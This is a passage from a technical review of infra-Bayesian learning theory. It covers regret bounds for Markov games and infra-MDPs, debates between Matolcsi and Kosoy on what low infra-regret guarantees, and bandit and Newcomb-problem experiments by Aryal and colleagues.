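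The algorithm's benchmark is also higher than the usual value of the game. It is the value the agent could guarantee if, in each state, the opponent could play only the mixtures of moves it actually played there. If the opponent's strategy never changes, this benchmark is the reward of the best policy. The narrowest true law plays a similar role for infra-regret.

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the regret of this type of algorithm gets stuck at T^(2/3). Suppose the agent passes through the same state in every one of a million episodes. The opponent causes no loss there for the first 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average loss in that state never exceeds 0.01, so an algorithm that uses the average counts a total loss of at most 100, instead of the actual 10,000, when choosing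 actions earlier in the episode.

Forgetting old episodes would reduce this delay, but the agent would then have to keep relearning which actions are good. If it remembers about W episodes, the delay adds about W to the regret and the relearning adds about T/√W. The total is smallest when W is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). The paper proves that one such algorithm cannot achieve a lower order of regret, whatever fixed rate of forgetting it uses.

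The new algorithm avoids the problem by evaluating whole tables of predictions. Each table predicts the remaining loss in every state, and the algorithm learns a separate policy for each table. After each episode, it lowers the weight of tables whose predictions were too low. When it chooses an action, it can weight the tables differently in each state, so that the predictions at successive steps are consistent whatever the opponent does.

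In every episode, the algorithm solves an optimization problem to balance the risk of understating the real loss against the noise in its estimates. If it always followed the table with the lowest predicted loss in each state, its predictions would never understate the real loss on average, but it might rely on tables that have almost no weight overall, which would make its estimates very noisy.

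This gives a regret of order H^(3/2) × S√(AT) for simultaneous games with arbitrary opponents, where S counts the states across all steps. Appel and Kosoy's bound is H × S^(3/2) × √(AT), where S is the number of states per step and the total reward is at most 1. Under those conventions, the new bound is H^(3/2) × S√(AT), which coincidentally has the same form as before. The two bounds are equal when H = S, and the new one is smaller when there are more states per step than steps. The new bound also holds for the harder benchmark of simultaneous games.

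The result is very recent. The paper states that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced the algorithm and the proofs, and that the authors verified all the mathematics.

The algorithm is no more practical than Appel and Kosoy's. The number of tables can reach (HT + 1)^S, which is about 10⁶³ for a two-step game with ten states in total and a million episodes. Liu and colleagues leave a polynomial-time version as an open question. Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for infra-MDPs in the worst case.

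| Setting | Growth with T | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the opponent's moves | √T | Yes |
| Opponent unseen, few changes of policy | √T | Yes |
| Opponent unseen, arbitrary | T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Opponent unseen, arbitrary | √T | No |

### Larger state spaces and unbroken lives

All these bounds for unseen opponents assume a finite table of states and a reset after each episode. An agent in a rich environment rarely sees the same state twice, so a bound that grows with S is of little use unless merging states leaves only a few.

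More is known when the agent can see the opponent's moves. In 2020, Qiaomin Xie and colleagues proved a √T regret bound for episodic games in which the rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, which lets the agent generalize between states. In 2017, Chen-Yu Wei, Yi-Te Hong and Chi-Jen Lu proved a sublinear regret bound for games that never reset, provided the players can move between the states. Neither algorithm can run in an infra-MDP, because both need to know which distribution the environment picked.

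Researchers have also developed methods for ordinary MDPs that change over time, and an unseen opponent has the same effect as such a change. Liu and colleagues considered applying these methods to games. However, the regret of existing methods is measured against stronger benchmarks, such as the best policy for each episode separately, so their regret bounds grow in proportion to T in the worst case.

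Appel and Kosoy's general theorem could also be applied beyond the tabular case, to infra-MDPs whose states share unknown parameters, as the arms of Kosoy's linear bandits do. This would require bounding the DEC of such a class and building an estimator for it. Appel and Kosoy's partial halfspace laws may be a starting point, because for each state the estimator only has to learn a guaranteed value and one action that achieves it. If a few parameters determined these values, the number of unknowns would no longer have to grow with S.

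The proof for episodes doesn't extend directly to a single life without resets, where only asymptotic results are known for laws. The proof uses the value of each state at each step, computed backward from a known end of the episode, and it assumes that the agent's actions in one episode don't affect where it starts the next.

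## What the guarantees are worth when no precise model is true

Regret bounds for laws matter most to an agent that has no true precise model of the world. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Gelb considers this setting relevant to various scenarios that matter for AI alignment. The case for infra-Bayesian learning in this setting has four steps:

1. Some law in the agent's class is true of the world.
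2. The agent has low infra-regret under that law.
3. The agent therefore earns nearly the law's maximin value.
4. That value is worth having.

The third step follows from the definition of infra-regret, so the argument depends on the other three steps, which conflict to some extent. A wide law is more likely to be true but guarantees less, while a class with many narrow laws guarantees more but takes longer to learn.

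### Laws that leave out detail

Any class that includes the law permitting every outcome contains a true law, but that law is not useful. Kosoy argues that the class probably also contains a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth.

The class of all bandit laws always contains a true law, but the classes in Kosoy's linear bandits may not. In the traffic example, every law in the class keeps the expected number of trips from A the same each day. If the city grows and this number rises from 0.8 to 0.9 over the years, none of the laws is true and the regret bound no longer applies.

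A law is also false if the true rate is just outside its range. For example, the law "0.5 to 0.7" is false for a lever that pays at a rate of 0.49. Widening the range to start at 0.49 would lower the guarantee by only 0.01, but this helps only if the class contains the wider law.

An agent in an open world needs a class of laws rich enough to contain a good coarse law for almost any environment, but simple enough to compute with. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) expresses doubt that theorists can say anything meaningful about which classes are realistic.

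Kosoy replied in a comment that it seems natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. In her view, a simplicity prior over programs with bounded resources almost works. It is intractable only for complicated reasons of computational complexity, which might not apply to some variant. She also noted that simple deep learning algorithms do well in many domains, and suspected that such a prior explains their success. Another option is an agent that represents its hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do.

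These are reasons for hope, but nobody has constructed such a class of laws. Computational complexity is a serious obstacle even in small problems, as Kosoy and Pathak's NP-hardness results for bandits show. Deep learning's success is also only weak evidence about laws, because no theorem links it to low infra-regret.

### Low regret under a true law

The evidence for the second step depends on the class. For bandits with a few arms, standard algorithms have infra-regret of order √T. For infra-MDPs with ten states, the known bounds guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 only after tens of millions of episodes, and for a single life without resets the only results are asymptotic.

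All of these results assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps, and that the real world is full of them, death being the most obvious. Infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve this problem.

### A failure that laws prevent, and one they allow

In an earlier example, a policy with low regret on every bandit earned nothing if the bits alternated 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. As long as the pattern lasted, it played Y, which gave a reward of 0, instead of X, which gave 1.

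Laws prevent this failure. The law that allows every bit sequence has a maximin value of 1 per step, because X always gives 1. The endless pattern is consistent with this law, and the policy earns nothing on it, so the policy's infra-regret is T. An agent with low infra-regret therefore has to play X almost always.

Matolcsi found that the failure returns if the bits affect the reward. Suppose the reward is 1, reduced by 0.9 if the bit is 1 and by 0.09 if the agent plays Y. Each law gives a range for the probability that the bit is 1, and this range is the same for both actions, so X is the best action under every law. The policy again plays Y as long as the bits alternate, and X forever after the first deviation.

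The total infra-regret of this policy is below 0.2 under every law, however long it runs. If the law's range is narrow, the pattern soon breaks. If the range is wide, an environment that produces as many 1s as possible is worse for the agent than one that keeps the pattern going, because each 0 in the pattern reduces the agent's loss by up to 0.9, while each Y adds only 0.09.

If the bits alternate forever, the policy earns 0.46 a round, while always playing X would earn 0.55. The only true law in the class is the one that permits every probability, and its maximin value is 0.1. The policy earns far more than this law guarantees but still makes the same avoidable mistake every round.

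The result requires each law to have the same range for both actions. Suppose the class also contains a law under which X always brings a 0 and Y may bring anything. This law's maximin value is 1, so the policy would lose 0.54 a round under it if the pattern continued. To avoid this loss, the policy has to try X occasionally. But it can go back to playing Y if the pattern continues through these trials, so the failure remains possible.

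### How much a coarse law helps

A law with states can describe the alternating sequence exactly, which removes this failure. No law with finitely many states exactly describes the sequence that is 1 at square-free positions (those not divisible by any square number above 1) and 0 elsewhere, but some describe part of it. For example, a law can require every fourth and every ninth bit to be 0.

Let c be the share of 0s that a true law guarantees, and z the actual share in the sequence. The law's maximin value is 0.1 + 0.9c. An agent that plays Y in a share y of the rounds earns 0.1 + 0.9z − 0.09y. Low infra-regret therefore requires, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run, that

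y ≤ 10 × (z − c)

In the square-free sequence, about 39.2% of the bits are 0. The table shows how much room each law leaves for playing Y.

| Positions where the bit must be 0 | Guaranteed share of 0s | Maximin value | Largest share of rounds with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 | 25% | 0.33 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 33.3% | 0.40 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 and 25 | 36% | 0.42 | 32% |
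| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 37.3% | 0.44 | 19% |

Matolcsi used the law for multiples of 4 and 9 to show that an infra-Bayesian agent can't play Y all the time on this sequence, although a classical learner with finite-state hypotheses can. This is an improvement, but the agent may still play Y in more than half of the rounds. Narrower laws reduce this share, and for an agent that learns all laws of this kind, it goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. However, the laws quickly become complicated. The law for multiples of 4 and 9 repeats every 36 rounds, the next every 900, and the last in the table every 44,100.

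These laws are not communicating, because the environment may never produce a 1 where it has a choice. But they return to their starting state at the end of every cycle, which satisfies Kosoy's weaker condition.

Matolcsi thinks this example illustrates the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning. The hope is that a class of laws might be small enough for an agent to handle and still approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet, so closely that serious failures would count as infra-regret.

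The infra-Bayes-optimal policy has a similar weakness. In the classical example of an agent that believes false messages, the bits spell out a promise of reward for playing Y, and the promise is never kept. Suppose the prior gives a high weight to laws under which such messages appear and the promises are genuine, and a low weight to other laws that require messages. Under a law that merely permits messages, the worst environment contains none, because 1s are worse for the agent. Planning to obey the messages therefore loses nothing under that law and gains something under the laws with genuine promises, so the optimal policy obeys them. A simplicity prior might prevent this, but it might also prevent it for an ordinary Bayesian.

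### The hot stove

Matolcsi argues that an agent with low infra-regret may still fail to act on a simple regularity, such as that a hot stove burns. In his example, the agent has learned that the stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. Then it stops raining and the agent finds a coin. This luck, which its laws don't cover, is worth more than avoiding a burn, so the agent may touch the stove and still do better than its guarantee.

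In the game with X and Y, playing Y corresponds to touching the stove, and the bits correspond to everything else that happens. If the agent knows only that Y carries a penalty of 0.09, its maximin value is 0.1. By the formula above, it can play Y in every round without any infra-regret if at least 10% of the bits are 0. Matolcsi concedes that the stove story is somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if some law in the class explains most of the good luck.

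A natural remedy is to add laws under which the stove burns and the rest of the world is good on average to some given degree. With a fine enough grid of such laws, the agent could touch the stove only rarely. Matolcsi points out that the average is hard to define. A law could require at least 35 good bits in every 100 rounds. But if the bits come in runs of 0s and 1s that keep getting longer, every such law that guarantees any good bits eventually becomes false. Averaging over the agent's whole discounted life does not work either, because the law would then depend on the discount factor γ.

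A law can also constrain the average over all rounds so far, without a fixed window or a discount factor. For example, it could require at least 30% of the first n bits to be 0 for every n above 1,000. This law is true if the bits come in runs of doubling length (one 0, two 1s, four 0s and so on), because the share of 0s never falls below a third. The law raises a patient agent's maximin value from 0.1 to about 0.37. But on these bits the agent can still earn 0.46 by always playing Y, because 0s make up about half of its discounted life. Checking the law also requires an unbounded count, so the theorems about finitely many states don't cover it.

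### Whether the agent should ever touch the stove

Kosoy objected that the story misrepresents what the agent is doing. An agent touches the stove to test hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and it can't learn without exploring. Early experiments with chemicals may also have looked foolish, but they led to fertilizers and medicines.

Matolcsi answered that his agent has finished exploring, since the stove has already burned it many times. He wrote that the problem may be unavoidable, but he still found it odd that good weather can remove the guarantee that the agent will leave the stove alone.

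Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't prevent this, but expected natural algorithms to behave better. An algorithm like UCB picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis made touching it worthwhile. In the game with X and Y, IUCB would always play X if it used the obvious best action for each law.

The difficulty is that a law can have several optimal policies. For example, under the law that permits any bits, always playing X is optimal, and so is playing Y right after every 0 and X otherwise. The worst environment for the second policy never produces a 0, because a 0 would gain the agent 0.9 and lose it only 0.09 in the next round. The policy therefore never plays Y in the worst case.

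To exclude such policies, Kosoy suggested that a learner should converge to a *robustly optimal* policy for the true law, meaning a limit of optimal policies for the same law with a little noise added. With noise, 0s sometimes occur even in the worst case, and playing Y after them is a waste.

She then withdrew the proposal. Two laws can be true at once, one narrower than the other, and in general no policy is optimal for both. Requiring only robust optimality for some narrower version of the true law would allow the bad policy again, because playing Y might cause 0s under one of those narrower laws. Assuming that the environment can't react to the agent's actions would help, but Kosoy was unsure whether the requirement would then be consistent. She guessed that it would be if the agent could randomize in a way the environment can't observe, but that assumption makes it harder to model environments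 that predict the agent.

She tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally. If its prior is rich enough, it can never be certain that the stove always burns, or that touching it has no good effects elsewhere.

Matolcsi concluded that the performance guarantees theorists can prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments are "pretty weak", although better than the classical ones. Kosoy's later thesis and her papers with Appel and Pathak show how quickly infra-regret can shrink. Faster rates don't address Matolcsi's examples, which concern what an agent may still do when it has almost no infra-regret.

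### What a guaranteed value leaves out

Even when a true law is informative, its maximin value can be far below what the agent could earn. A bandit law has to hold in every round, so its value depends on each arm's worst round. If an arm has an expected reward of 0.9 in every round except one, when it has 0, then the arm's worst-case expected reward under any true bandit law is 0. An adversarial bandit algorithm would still earn nearly 0.9 per round over a long run.

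Aryal and colleagues built an agent that shows this drawback in practice. To check their code, they first gave it a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents' regret curves were identical in four two-armed bandits.

The next test of the agent used two arms whose payout rates could change in every round. The rate of arm 1 always lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and that of arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent's only hypothesis was the law with these two ranges. The law's maximin value is 0.4, which arm 2 guarantees, so the agent always pulled arm 2.

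The following table shows the expected results over 1,000 rounds if the rates stay constant.

| Rate of arm 1 | Rate of arm 2 | Reward from always pulling arm 2 | Regret against the better arm | Shortfall from the maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 800 | 0 | −400 |

If arm 1 is better, regret against the better arm grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the agent never switches. But the agent never gets less than the maximin value, and it gets exactly that value in the worst case, so its infra-regret is 0. The difference between the two regrets is the value lost by planning robustly.

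Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with classical agents that were each certain of one corner of the allowed range. An agent certain that the rates are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1. It can lose up to 0.5 a round against the better arm, compared with 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent. However, only this corner of the four leads to arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also choose arm 2, so the result shows mainly that a bad prior can do harm.

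The paper also calls never switching to arm 1 correct under Knightian uncertainty, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its rate. This is true of an agent that must guarantee exactly 0.4 a round, but a learner can give up a small part of the guarantee for a chance to do better. For example, the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 has regret of about 37, ignoring constants, against the best arm in hindsight over 1,000 rounds with two arms. It would earn at least about 363 in the worst case, and about 663 if arm 1 steadily gave 0.7 and arm 2 gave 0.4.

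The infra-Bayesian agent never learns because its class contains a single law. If the class also contained the law with rates of exactly 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would have to learn when to switch to arm 1.

### A predictor that reads the policy

Another experiment uses Newcomb's problem, in which the environment reacts to the agent's policy. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that contains $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with probability α.

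Taking only the opaque box yields 10α dollars on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better if α is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy.

This shows that the agent can plan correctly when outcomes depend on its policy, but it had nothing to learn because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. An ordinary bandit algorithm could also find the better policy by treating each of the two policies as an arm, provided the predictor responds to the policy the algorithm selects in each round.

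### The trap bandit

In the last experiment, the agent could learn. It chose between two arms with payout rates of 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which was which. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm sometimes gave a reward of −1,000. The published regrets imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the −1,000 reward had a probability of 1% per pull. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm therefore yields 9.6 less per pull on average than the other arm, while in a safe world it yields 0.4 more.

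The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents instead assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The greedy ones always chose the arm with the highest expected reward, and the others used Thompson sampling. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

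| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 125 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950 | 64.5% |
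| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The misinformed Bayesian kept pulling the dangerous arm until a catastrophe revealed the risk. With a 1% chance per pull, a catastrophe occurs within 100 pulls about 63% of the time, close to the observed 65%.

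In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss was 39.6, almost the most it could lose by avoiding the better arm, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. If we take the medians as typical, worst-case planning reduces loss by about 600 in a risky world and increases it by about 39 in a safe one. Its average loss is therefore lower than that of a Bayesian whose prior is 1% if more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

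The result depends heavily on the prior the experimenters chose for the Bayesian. If the probability of a risky world is r, the better-paying but dangerous arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r, which is less than 0.3 when r is above 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% on risky worlds would therefore also avoid that arm, even though its prior would be badly wrong in a population where 99% of worlds are risky.

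The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on the experimenters' choice of which worlds it considers possible. Suppose they had added worlds in which the lower-paying arm carries the catastrophe instead. An agent that knew which arm paid more but had no other evidence would then get its best one-round guarantee by choosing between the arms with a fair coin toss. In the risky worlds of the experiment, it would pull the dangerous arm half the time until it learned more.

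The dangerous arm is not a trap in the usual sense, because its harm lasts only one round and the agent can stop pulling it. If the safe and risky worlds were separate laws, a sufficiently patient agent could test the better arm a few hundred times. After 500 pulls without a catastrophe, it could be fairly confident that the arm was safe, since a dangerous arm would produce such a run less than 1% of the time. But if the arm is dangerous, an agent that pulls it up to 500 times and stops at the first catastrophe loses about 950 on average, which is far too much for a run of 100 rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't test the regret bounds, which only become informative over long horizons.

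The experiment also doesn't test learning when no precise model is true. Each world in it is one of the Bayesian agents' hypotheses, so the problem is realizable. The Bayesian agents failed because they gave the true hypothesis too little weight. The bandit with changing rates comes closer to the non-realizable case, but the agent didn't learn anything there. Aryal and colleagues present their agent as a proof of concept for problems with finitely many outcomes, no states and few hypotheses, and leave larger problems and decisions over several steps to future work.
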